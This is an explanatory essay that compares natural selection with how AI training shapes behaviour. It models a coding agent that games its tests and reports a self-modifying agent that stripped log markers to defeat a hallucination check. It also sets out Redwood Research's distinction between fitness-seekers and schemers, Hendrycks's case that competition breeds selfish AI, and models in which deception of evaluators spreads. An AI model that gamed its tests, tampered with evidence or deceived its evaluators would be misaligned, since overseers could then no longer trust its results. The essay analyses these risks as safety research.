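Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) found in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that a designer who wants an agent to be as fit as possible can do much better by rewarding something other than fitness itself.

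They start with a learning agent, a set of possible environments and a function F that scores the agent's whole history h. The optimal reward function is the one that maximises

E[F(h)]

where E averages over the environments and over the histories that result when the agent learns from that reward. F is an objective score, f, although they call it fitness. Their agents don't reproduce either. The program simply tried every reward function on a long list.

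In the first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Their positions vary between environments. Each time the agent eats, it stops being hungry for one step and scores one point. Drinking scores nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at every step after a drink. The list contained 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst. This was the best:

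| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, being thirsty lowers the reward by 0.04, even though thirst has no direct effect on the score. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst while the agent was hungry. The size of the penalty also mattered, because agents rewarded too much for not being thirsty didn't eat often enough.

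The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat in the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a half-open box slightly less than a closed one, so agents learned to open boxes before the food appeared. When it did, they began eating at nearly their full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening a box let them eat.

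These rewards work better than using fitness itself as the reward because the agent has limited time to learn. Q-learning eventually finds the best behaviour for any reward, so an agent with unlimited time could do well if its reward were simply its fitness score. But the agent needs many steps to discover that drinking leads to eating, and one penalised for thirst from the start can skip much of that learning. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as on the score, and a faster learner might need no penalty for thirst.

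This weakens one reading of the evolution analogy. If people want food and sex instead of genetic fitness, that is not necessarily a failure to pass on the standard used in selection, because these desires may have produced more offspring than a direct desire for fitness would have.

### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

Singh and colleagues still had to write F, but *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates evolution without it. The agents are discs that push themselves around a walled area and eat food by touching it. Eating adds energy, while moving and staying alive use it up. At each step, an agent has some chance of producing a child and some chance of dying. More energy makes reproduction more likely, and old age or low energy makes death more likely.

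Each agent learns from its own reward function:

reward = a × food eaten + 0.01 × b × strength of movement

A child inherits a and b with small random changes. It inherits nothing its parent learned, so it must learn to find food using only the reward it was born with. In the first agents, a and b were close to zero. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for about ten million steps each, or 300 to 400 generations.

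The food weight a became positive in all five runs, and usually exceeded 4, although no one had scored the agents for eating or specified that food was good. If the sign had been random, the chance of all five being positive would have been one in 32.

The movement weight b was less predictable. In three runs it became slightly negative, as expected if it discouraged wasted energy, but in the other two it became strongly positive. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a liking for movement helps newborns explore before they have found any food. The positive values could also be partly due to drift, since a and b wander towards their upper and lower limits even when they mutate without selection. A neutral shadow like the one Bedau and his colleagues used would help to separate the two explanations, but the runs did not include one.

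Selection shaped the rewards only where they affected survival. In a smaller area with the same supply of food, agents lived about 19 times as long and neither weight changed much. When the food kept moving from corner to corner, b became mostly negative in all five runs.

In a world that also contained poisonous items, which reduced an agent's energy, agents in most runs surprisingly evolved a positive reward for eating them, though a smaller one than for ordinary food. Rewards for food with little nutritional value ranged from negative to positive. Selection can therefore produce rewards that don't match what helps the agent, as long as the mismatch reduces its fitness only slightly or its other rewards compensate.

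Kanagawa and Doya decided that reward could depend on food and movement, and they chose rates of energy use that would let populations survive. When movement used 50% more energy, five of ten test populations died out. But they let the signs and sizes of a and b evolve.

Rewards can also change from within a simulation by means other than selection. In *Continuously Evolving Rewards in an Open-Ended Environment*, agents' reward functions change while they learn. Without outside intervention, the population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but turned out to be harmful.

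In all these models, whether the reward counts as external depends on whether we mean learning or evolution. The agent can't change the reward by learning, but the reward evolves in the population as a trait, like leaf hair.

### When a designer writes the reward

Mathewson (2024) notes in *The Reward Problem* that in most reinforcement learning research, a person explicitly programs the reward. For an agent that writes code, the reward might be the share of tests that its program passes. In supervised learning, where a system learns from examples with known answers, the designer writes a loss instead.

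The update rule refers to this number directly. A basic rule for reinforcement learning is

change in weights = α × (R − R̄) × ∇ ln π(action)

Here π(action) is the probability that the agent gave to the action it took, and ∇ ln π is the direction in which its weights would move to make that action more likely. R is the reward, R̄ is the average reward and α sets the step size. The weights move in the direction of ∇ ln π if the reward is above average and in the opposite direction if it is below.

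A reward function written by a designer is an objective score, f, and the update rule acts as a selection scheme by turning scores into changes in how common each behaviour is. The designer may also select among reward functions. A team that tries ten of them and keeps the one whose agent does best on a separate test does by hand what Singh and colleagues did by exhaustive search. The reward is then both written and selected, with the separate test serving as the objective for that selection.

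### Training as selection among behaviours

The resemblance between training and selection is exact in simple cases. Evolutionary theorists describe how types spread with the replicator equation, in which x is a type's share of the population, r is its growth rate and r̄ is the population's average growth rate:

rate of change of x = x × (r − r̄)

Suppose an agent has an adjustable preference θ for each of a few options and picks an option with probability proportional to e^θ. The natural policy gradient, one method of training the agent, measures the size of an update by how much the choice probabilities change instead of how much the preferences do. Here it raises each θ at a rate equal to that option's reward, r. The logarithm of an option's probability, x, is θ minus the logarithm of the sum of all the e^θ. The first term grows at rate r and the second at a rate equal to the average reward,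 r̄, so x grows at rate x × (r − r̄). This is the replicator equation with reward as the growth rate.

Suppose a coding agent can either solve a task honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or exploit the tests, for a reward of 1.0. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of replacing the tests with code that always reports success. At first, the agent exploits the tests in 1% of its attempts.

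The simplest update multiplies each behaviour's share by its reward and divides by the mean reward, just as relative fitness multiplied the plants' shares in the meadow. The mean reward at the start is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.802, so the exploit's share rises from 1% to 0.01 × 1.0/0.802, or about 1.25%. The odds of an exploit against an honest solution grow by a factor of 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 in each round.

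| Round | Share of attempts that exploit the tests | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.802 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 0.817 |
| 20 | 46.7% | 0.893 |
| 21 | 52.3% | 0.905 |
| 30 | 89.1% | 0.978 |
| 40 | 98.7% | 0.997 |

The exploit makes up more than half of the attempts after about 21 rounds. Someone who watched only the mean reward would see steady improvement. If the exploit begins at one attempt in 10,000 instead of one in 100, it reaches half after 42 rounds, which is only about twice as long. But if the agent never tries it, its share stays at zero.

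Adding 100 to both rewards would increase the number of rounds from 21 to more than 2,300, just as it slowed proportional selection among the four candidates. This update also doesn't work for negative rewards, since a share can't be negative. The replicator equation avoids both problems by using differences between rewards. With it, the exploit takes 23 units of time to reach a share of one half, whatever constant the designer adds.

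The ordinary policy gradient, which measures an update by the change in the weights, is slower here because it increases the exploit's share, x, in proportion to x²(1 − x)² instead of x(1 − x). The difference is large when x is small. With the same step size, the exploit takes about 270 units of time to reach a share of one half. All these methods eventually favour the same behaviour, but in a short training run the exploit might take over early under one rule and still be uncommon at the end under another.

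### Does the agent want reward?

The calculation does not depend on what the agent wants, so it would be the same whether the agent overwrote test files out of habit or because it wanted a high score.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that people often confuse these possibilities. They assume that training an agent with reward makes it want reward, and that a capable agent would therefore try to take control of whatever issues the reward. Turner replied that reward is a signal that strengthens the computations that led to it. An agent that earned reward by writing working code might end up with a drive to make code work, or with a large set of programming habits, and it need not have any concept of reward. The update comes after the action, and an agent can keep acting the same way after training ends and rewards stop.

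Some systems do contain something that looks like a reward. In actor–critic training, one part of the agent chooses actions and another, the critic, learns to predict future reward. *Reward Function Design* points out that when such an agent judges a complicated plan, it generally uses the critic rather than the written reward function. Training pushes the critic's estimates towards the written reward, but the two can differ in situations unlike those in training. This supports Turner, because the agent judges the plan by something it learned.

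With enough training, an agent will behave *as if* it wanted reward on the training tasks, provided that it has tried the most rewarded behaviour. After 40 rounds, our coding agent almost always takes the higher-reward option. What the agent wants still matters, because different motives can lead to different behaviour on other tasks. For example, if a new task doesn't let the agent edit the tests, an agent with a habit of overwriting test files may solve the task honestly, while one that wants a high score will look for another loophole.

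Another objection is that a capable model may know it is in training and work out what its graders reward. Aiming for reward would then help it on every task, whereas a habit of overwriting test files helps on only some. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) reports "signs of reward-seeking variants in some current models". Turner seems right about how reward works in this kind of training, and right that it doesn't automatically make a model want reward. But if an agent already wanted reward and acted on that successfully, the same mechanism could strengthen the desire.

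Turner's argument doesn't apply to some agents. A program that plans by calculating the written reward of each possible future does aim at that reward, because the designer built it into the planning.

### The fitness of a motivation

In its 2025 behavioural selection model, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treats what an agent wants as a question about selection. The unit that varies and spreads is a motivation, or more generally a "cognitive pattern" that influences what the AI does. A motivation's fitness depends on whether the actions it leads to cause that motivation to keep influencing the AI after deployment. This is a kind of biological fitness, w, with influence in place of offspring. Reward matters because it is one cause of that influence, along with others such as the developers' decision about which version to release.

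As on the propensity interpretation, a fit motivation isn't one that in fact persisted but one whose actions tend to make it persist.

According to Redwood Research, three families of motivation could be about as fit as possible:

- **Fitness-seekers** want to keep their influence, or want something that leads closely to it, such as high reward.
- **Schemers** want something further off, such as long-term power, and seek influence as a means to it.
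- **Kludges** are mixtures of more specific drives that together lead to the best-rewarded behaviour in training.

All three could exploit the tests in our example, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Like the botanist with the silver paint, developers would need a situation where the motivations lead to different actions.

Redwood Research proposes one such situation, which it calls an honest test. Developers put an AI in an isolated container, truthfully offer it full control over its own training there, and watch what it does. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, even if it knows developers will then refuse to deploy it. An AI that wants influence in deployment should decline. For the first AI, the action with the highest reward is also the one most likely to end the motivation's influence, so a high f goes with a low w.

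However, the AI might not believe the offer. Redwood Research accepts that developers may first need to build a reputation for honesty, and that training an AI on its responses to these tests could teach it to distrust them. Removing every AI that fails would also change the selection criterion, because motivations that avoid detection would be fitter than those that pursue reward openly.

The update rule can also separate reward from fitness. Many training methods limit how far a single step can change the probability of an action, often to around 20%. In the first round of our example, such a limit would reduce the growth in the exploit's share from 25% to 20%. Raising the reward for the exploit from 1 to 10 would then not make it spread any faster in that round. An agent that took large risks for extremely high rewards could lose influence to one that collected moderate rewards reliably.

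Conversely, developers can change which motivations are fit without changing the reward function. In a technique called inoculation prompting, they tell the AI during training that it may, or even should, exploit the tests. An AI that wants to follow instructions will then exploit the tests too, and will get as much reward as an AI that wants reward. Training no longer favours the AI that wants reward, and developers can later give instructions that don't permit exploits.

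### How much the model can predict

The most serious difficulty with the behavioural selection model is that several motivations are often equally fit. Redwood Research breaks the tie with what it calls implicit priors, which are properties other than fitness, such as simplicity, that make a motivation more likely to arise. A single goal that applies to every task is reinforced on every task, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. A schemer also has to reason that it should seek reward for the sake of its long-term goal and stop if doing so no longer helps. Training never uses the reasoning about stopping, so it might disappear and leave a fitness-seeker.

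These arguments are plausible, but they depend less on selection than on how easily a neural network comes to represent one motivation rather than another, which the model does little to explain. Human evolution, though only one example, produced something closer to a kludge of motives. Redwood Research itself considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and expects real systems to have mixed motives.

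Training also may not find the fittest motivation. An early habit may earn enough reward that the agent never explores anything better, just as a population can get stuck on a low fitness peak. Redwood Research replies that fitness should be a good guide where selection is strong and no such barriers exist. That condition is reasonable, and similar to the one Birch attaches to claims that organisms are well adapted, but someone has to check that it holds for each system.

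Selection in training also can't explain later changes in an AI's goals. An AI might reflect on its goals during deployment and revise them, and instances might pass the new goals to one another through shared memory. Redwood Research thinks such reflection could favour long-term goals, because a goal like maximising the current reward gives an AI little reason to preserve that goal. An account of AI motives would then have to include this later process, in which the written reward may play no part.

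### Where the parallel fails

Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, whereas a gradient gives the direction in which a small change to a network's weights reduces the loss fastest. In a network with a million weights, a random step of the same length usually points almost at right angles to that direction and typically changes the loss by only about a thousandth as much (one over the square root of the number of weights). Half of those random steps also make the loss worse. Selection has to test many variants to make up for this.

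Reinforcement learning lies between natural selection and supervised learning. The agent has to try an exploit before reward can reinforce it, just as a mutation has to occur before selection can favour it. Once the agent has tried it, the update rule calculates how to adjust every weight to make the exploit more likely. In supervised learning, the system doesn't need to try the right answer first. If the answer is in the training data, a single update can make it more likely, even if the system had given it a one-in-a-million chance and had never produced it.

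The other main difference is that weights do not reproduce. Training usually changes one set of weights repeatedly, so there are no parents or offspring, and no weights have a w in the ordinary sense. Instead, the share of attempts in which a behaviour appears rises and falls. We can count a behaviour's persistence as a kind of descent, as we did for strings that survive from one generation to the next in Adler's model. Then w is the behaviour's expected share in the next round divided by its present share. For the exploit in the first round, w is about 1.25.

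That number is easy to define because honest solutions and exploits are separate options in the example. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so reinforcing one behaviour changes others. An agent rewarded for exploiting tests in one programming language may start exploiting them in a second language, where it has never received any reward. The replicator equation for the second language would predict no change. Genes that affect several traits are a partial counterpart in biology, but selection for hairy plants in one meadow doesn't make the plants in another meadow hairier.

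Motivations are even harder to count. Biologists can tell where one plant ends and the next begins, and can trace a gene from parent to offspring, but nobody can yet reliably divide a network into separate motivations and measure the influence of each. So for now, w for a motivation is mostly a way of reasoning about what training might favour.

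## What goes wrong with a written objective, and what goes wrong without one?

A written objective fails when candidates can score well on it without doing what its author wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming. Without a written objective, there is nothing to game, but selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, whether or not it is useful.

### Falling over, somersaulting and deleting the answers

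Researchers in evolutionary computation have known about specification gaming for decades, but they mostly shared cases of it as funny stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts chosen from 90 submissions. Because these are the best stories, they can't show how often gaming happens, but Lehman and colleagues think the most common kind of surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select.

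In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, together with the neural networks that moved their joints. He hoped they would learn to walk or crawl, so the objective f was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to topple and settle before scoring began.

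Peter Krcah had more trouble with jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced a tall tower that never moved. He then scored the height reached by the block that started lowest, so that a tower would gain nothing by standing still. Some scores rose nearly tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he saw a long pole with a few large blocks on top, which kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air without ever jumping.

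GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them. In one experiment, f scored each program by how close its output was to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and f gave every candidate a perfect score when there was no correct output to compare against. Because the deletion made all the scores equal, it gave that candidate no advantage over its rivals, and selection could no longer favor any of them.

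GenProg also had to repair a sorting program, and f checked only whether the output was in order. The resulting program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. A programmer could prevent this by also checking that the output contains the same numbers as the input. Lehman and colleagues report that such changes to f, or bans on certain behaviour, eventually led GenProg to produce working repairs.

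### Breeding hens for eggs

An objective can fail even when it measures exactly what its author wants and has no loophole of the kind that specification gaming usually suggests. Poultry breeders who want more eggs can count them by the hen or by the cage. The choice matters because hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death.

In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) evaluated hens by cage. He housed each family together and either bred from the whole family or rejected it. Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*.

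| Group-selected hens | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. If the hens had survived for 348 days but kept laying at the old rate, each would have laid about 181 eggs. By generation 6, the selected hens died at about the same rate as unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%).

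*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later comparison with a commercial line. The company that owned this line had kept selecting hens for about 20 years for their productivity in single-bird cages. The control line came from the company's earlier stock, without further selection. All three lines had untrimmed beaks.

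| Line | Rank for eggs when housed alone | Deaths by 58 weeks in 12-bird cages |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial, selected by the hen | 1 | 89% |
| Selected by the cage | 2 | 20% |
| Unselected control | 3 | 54% |

In the 12-bird cages, the group-selected hens laid the most eggs. Both breeders had selected for egg production, but the other breeder's hens were the best layers only in solitary cages.

The company bred its line independently of Muir's experiment, so other differences between the breeding programmes may have contributed. Commercial farms also trim beaks and dim the lights, which reduces the killing. An experiment with quail, also described by Muir and colleagues, is a fairer test. The researchers used the same procedure in two populations to select individual birds for their weight at 43 days. In one population, relatives shared a cage, and in the other, the researchers assigned birds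 to cages at random. The response to selection was about ten times as large in the population caged with relatives, and the randomly caged population showed no significant response. Deaths from fighting and cannibalism were also lower among the birds caged with relatives, at 6.6% against 8.5%.

The geneticist Bruce Griffing had worked out why this happens. A gene can have a direct effect, d, on the number of eggs its carrier lays and a social effect, s, on the number laid by each cage-mate. In a cage of n hens, one carrier changes the total by

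d + (n − 1) × s

Suppose a gene makes its carrier lay 20 more eggs but makes each cage-mate lay five fewer. In a cage of nine hens with one carrier, the total falls by 8 × 5 − 20 = 20 eggs. A breeder who compares hens within a cage will keep the gene, but one who compares whole cages will reject it. Housing relatives together has a similar effect to comparing cages, because a carrier's sisters often carry the gene too and reduce her egg count.

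*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, which applies the lesson to how institutions evaluate scientists, explains that the most productive hens harm others. That explanation fits hens whose breeder compares them within a shared cage. But the company measured the commercial hens while they lived alone, so none of them could gain by pecking. Their objective omitted harm rather than rewarding it, and the genes that helped a hen lay well alone apparently made her more dangerous in company.

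### An agent that removed the evidence

Specification gaming also occurs when a language model writes the variations. In one experiment with the *Darwin Godel Machine*, the researchers wanted its self-modifying coding agents to stop hallucinating tool use, which means writing as though they had used a tool when they hadn't. The scoring function detected these false claims using special markers in an agent's log that indicated real tool use. An agent called node 114 removed the markers from its log, despite instructions not to change them. The function could no longer detect the hallucinations, so the agent scored highly without solving the problem. Another agent, node 96, scored 1.67 without gaming the objective, and its ancestors had made hallucinations easier to see in the logs.

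As with GenProg's text files, a candidate could alter the evidence used to score it. But GenProg makes random changes, so letting its programs read the scoring function would have made no difference. *Darwin Godel Machine* reports that the checking functions were hidden from the agents while they modified themselves, and that gaming was more frequent without this precaution. Knowledge of the objective makes an exploit more likely if whatever writes the changes can use that knowledge.

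Hiding the checker doesn't protect evidence that the agent itself produces. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. When an agent can rewrite its own logging, developers need an independent record of what it did.

### Will competition breed selfish AI?

Leaving out the objective removes its loopholes, along with any link between selection and what people want. Tierra's parasites spread although they contributed nothing to their hosts, and superstitions and catchy tunes can spread among people in the same way.

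The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that selection of this kind should worry us about AI. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out his argument before criticising it:

1. AI systems differ, some spread more than others, and developers carry features of existing systems over into new ones. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection therefore hold.
2. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or when others return the favour, and these are unlikely to hold between people and far more capable AI systems.
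3. Competition pushes companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents and to leave more decisions to them. Hendrycks expects those agents to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".
4. AI systems can reproduce and change much faster than people, so we should expect selfish AI systems to come to dominate us.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that "natural selection" has two senses in the argument. Lewontin's conditions hold in a dog breeder's kennel as well as in the wild, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people bred the gentle animals and killed or set aside the aggressive ones.

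Hendrycks ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection because, like Godfrey-Smith, he considers it of little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection happens, but reply that it does affect which traits spread, which is what Hendrycks is trying to predict. They are right about this, because Lewontin's conditions don't specify which traits raise w.

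They think AI development resembles domestication, which biologists usually define by human control of reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild. Developers also copy ideas from competitors and redesign whole systems, so AI lineages are more tangled than those of most animals and change in larger jumps.

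Hendrycks's point about competition still holds, since even companies that control their own products may be forced to cut corners. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation became safer in a competitive market because passengers avoided dangerous airlines and governments set standards. They accept that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and nobody fully understands how the systems work. But although breeders occasionally produced poisonous potatoes, they also succeeded for centuries without knowing about DNA.

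The comparison with domestication would fail if AI systems went "feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger if the copies also varied and competed for computing time and money. Such a situation could arise by accident, or because someone set up a contest for survival. Boudry and Friederich suggest that even then, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, in which case the selection would not be blind.

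Domestication is less reassuring than the example of gentle dogs implies. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated does not mean safe, since an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. The commercial hens suggest that breeders can also produce dangerous animals without trying to. The company controlled the hens' reproduction and selected for eggs, and the hens killed one another when they had to share a cage. Developers who control reproduction can select against selfishness only if they measure it in conditions where it appears. Many harms from AI may not be as easy to notice as air crashes.

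Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They object that this explanation of how AI becomes selfish already assumes a selfish AI. For natural selection to produce such an AI, deception and selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

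### When AI systems design their successors

Harris models a situation between domestication and going feral, in which AI systems design their successors but people still control the computers. People control the *fitness function*, which Harris defines as the amount of computing resources they allocate to a program's descendants. They can't set the probabilities that one program will design another, because these follow from how the programs work.

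Harris calls this quantity f, but here it is w, because it determines how much a program reproduces. People might base w on an objective score, such as performance on a computing task, or on their own judgement after talking to the AI.

A program's w covers only its immediate success, so Harris also defines a lineage exponent. Start with one unit of a program and let Z(s) be the total size of its lineage after s generations. Then

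lineage exponent = limit, as s → ∞, of Z(s)^(1/s)

This is the geometric mean, over the generations, of the average w within the lineage. (The limit doesn't always exist, for example if fitness alternates between high and low for longer and longer periods.)

Suppose program X has w = 3 but all its descendants have w = 1, while program Y has w = 1 and all its descendants have w = 2.

| Generation | Size of X's lineage | Size of Y's lineage |
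|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 |

The lineage exponents are 1 for X and 2 for Y, so Y's descendants take over even though X was three times as fit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* calls a similar measure in the Huxley-Gödel Machine "clade-level", where a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. A working system has to estimate such a measure from a finite number of descendants, whereas the lineage exponent is a limit that nobody can observe.

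Harris shows that giving more resources to better programs need not raise the average w. Suppose each program designs only one kind of successor, and every successor is half as fit as its parent. Each generation then contains only one kind of program, so people have nothing to choose between, and w falls towards zero. Fisher's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it assumes no mutation, and here every generation is a complete redesign. In the Price equation, the difference between parents and offspring outweighs the effect of selection.

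Harris admits that it seems odd for an intelligent program to design worse successors, though a temporary loss might be a necessary step towards something better. He therefore looks for conditions that rule out a permanent decline. His η-locking condition requires every program to have at least a fixed chance η of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same w as the original and produces only locked copies.

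Suppose a program with w = 2 appears alongside an equal amount of a program with w = 1.5 that always copies itself exactly. A tenth of the first program's successors are locked copies and the rest are failures that leave no descendants, so its lineage survives only through the locked copies. If each program starts with one unit, there are 0.2 units of locked copies after one generation. These then double every generation and outnumber the other program from the ninth generation onwards.

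If the fitness that programs can reach has an upper limit, η-locking guarantees that the average w approaches the highest reachable value. A weaker condition requires only that every program have at least a chance η of designing a successor no less fit than itself. This sets a lower bound on long-run growth but allows the average to keep rising and falling.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so hardly any programs are still designing anything new. The guarantee disappears if fitness has no upper limit. New programs with enormous w can then keep appearing, and if many of their successors are failures, a large share of the population may have low fitness at any given time.

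Reaching the highest w is good for people only if w correlates with usefulness. Harris shows that if the average usefulness of programs is bounded and changes smoothly with w, then under η-locking it approaches its value at the highest w, which may not be the greatest possible. If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, having nearly all programs close to the highest w would not be enough to prevent it.

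### When deceiving evaluators raises fitness

To study deception, Harris divides w into two parts:

w = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

Deception here means anything about a program that leads evaluators to give it more resources than its capability would earn. Harris assumes that fitness is the sum of capability and deception, and that programs pass the two on independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. If fitness is bounded and η-locking holds, both capability and deception approach their highest reachable values, because fitness can't reach its maximum while either falls short.

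For example, suppose that honest programs have w = 3, and equally capable deceptive programs have w = 4 because they mislead their evaluators. The ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by a factor of 4/3 per generation. If deceptive programs start as 1% of the population, they are the majority after 16 generations.

This answers the charge of circularity, because no program in the model has to be selfish or want anything. Programs that happen to mislead their evaluators get more resources, and their successors inherit the misleading traits.

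But Harris leaves out the response that Boudry and Friederich count on, which is that people learn from being deceived and change how they allocate resources. Programs in his model also do not communicate or adapt to what people do. If evaluators detected deception and cut off resources to the programs responsible, deception would contribute negatively to w and selection would remove it. Undetected deception would still spread. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well evaluators will detect deception, which can't be determined from the model.

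### Would objective criteria help?

Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Misleading people would then not help a program reproduce. He acknowledges that programs could still game the criteria.

The earlier exploits show how large that exception is. GenProg's tests and the hallucination check in the *Darwin Godel Machine* were both automatic, but candidates scored well on them without doing what the researchers wanted. Counting eggs is also objective, and the hen case involved no deception. Automatic scoring doesn't help if the score leaves out something important or if the programs can tamper with the evidence.

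An experiment by Charles Ofria, reported by Lehman and colleagues, is a more direct test of the proposal. Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. His organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and he wanted to keep them from getting faster during the experiment. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

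Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave organisms the same inputs, and that they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. He changed the test to use random inputs like those in the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage as the experiment ran and eliminating any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

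No human judged which organisms should survive, and the organisms had no concept of a test. Selection still produced behaviour that hid their abilities during the test, which is much of what makes deception dangerous. Harris claims only that objective criteria could remove selection for deceiving *human* evaluators. That claim holds, but people who rely on an automatic test can be misled just as badly by a program that defeats it.

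Taking people out of the process can also let these exploits go unnoticed, because people discovered many of them. Krcah had to watch his creatures to see that they were not jumping, and researchers had to inspect GenProg's output by hand to find that programs with perfect scores were broken. In another case from the collection, an evolutionary algorithm proposed underground rock layouts that scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert saw at once that they were absurd.

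If people delete the programs that look bad on inspection, looking good to people raises w again. Redwood Research noted the same problem for its honest tests. Developers could instead use inspections only to find faults in the objective, then correct the objective for every program. A program that misled the inspectors would no longer gain resources directly, but it could still gain indirectly, because an exploit that the inspectors overlooked would continue to earn high scores.
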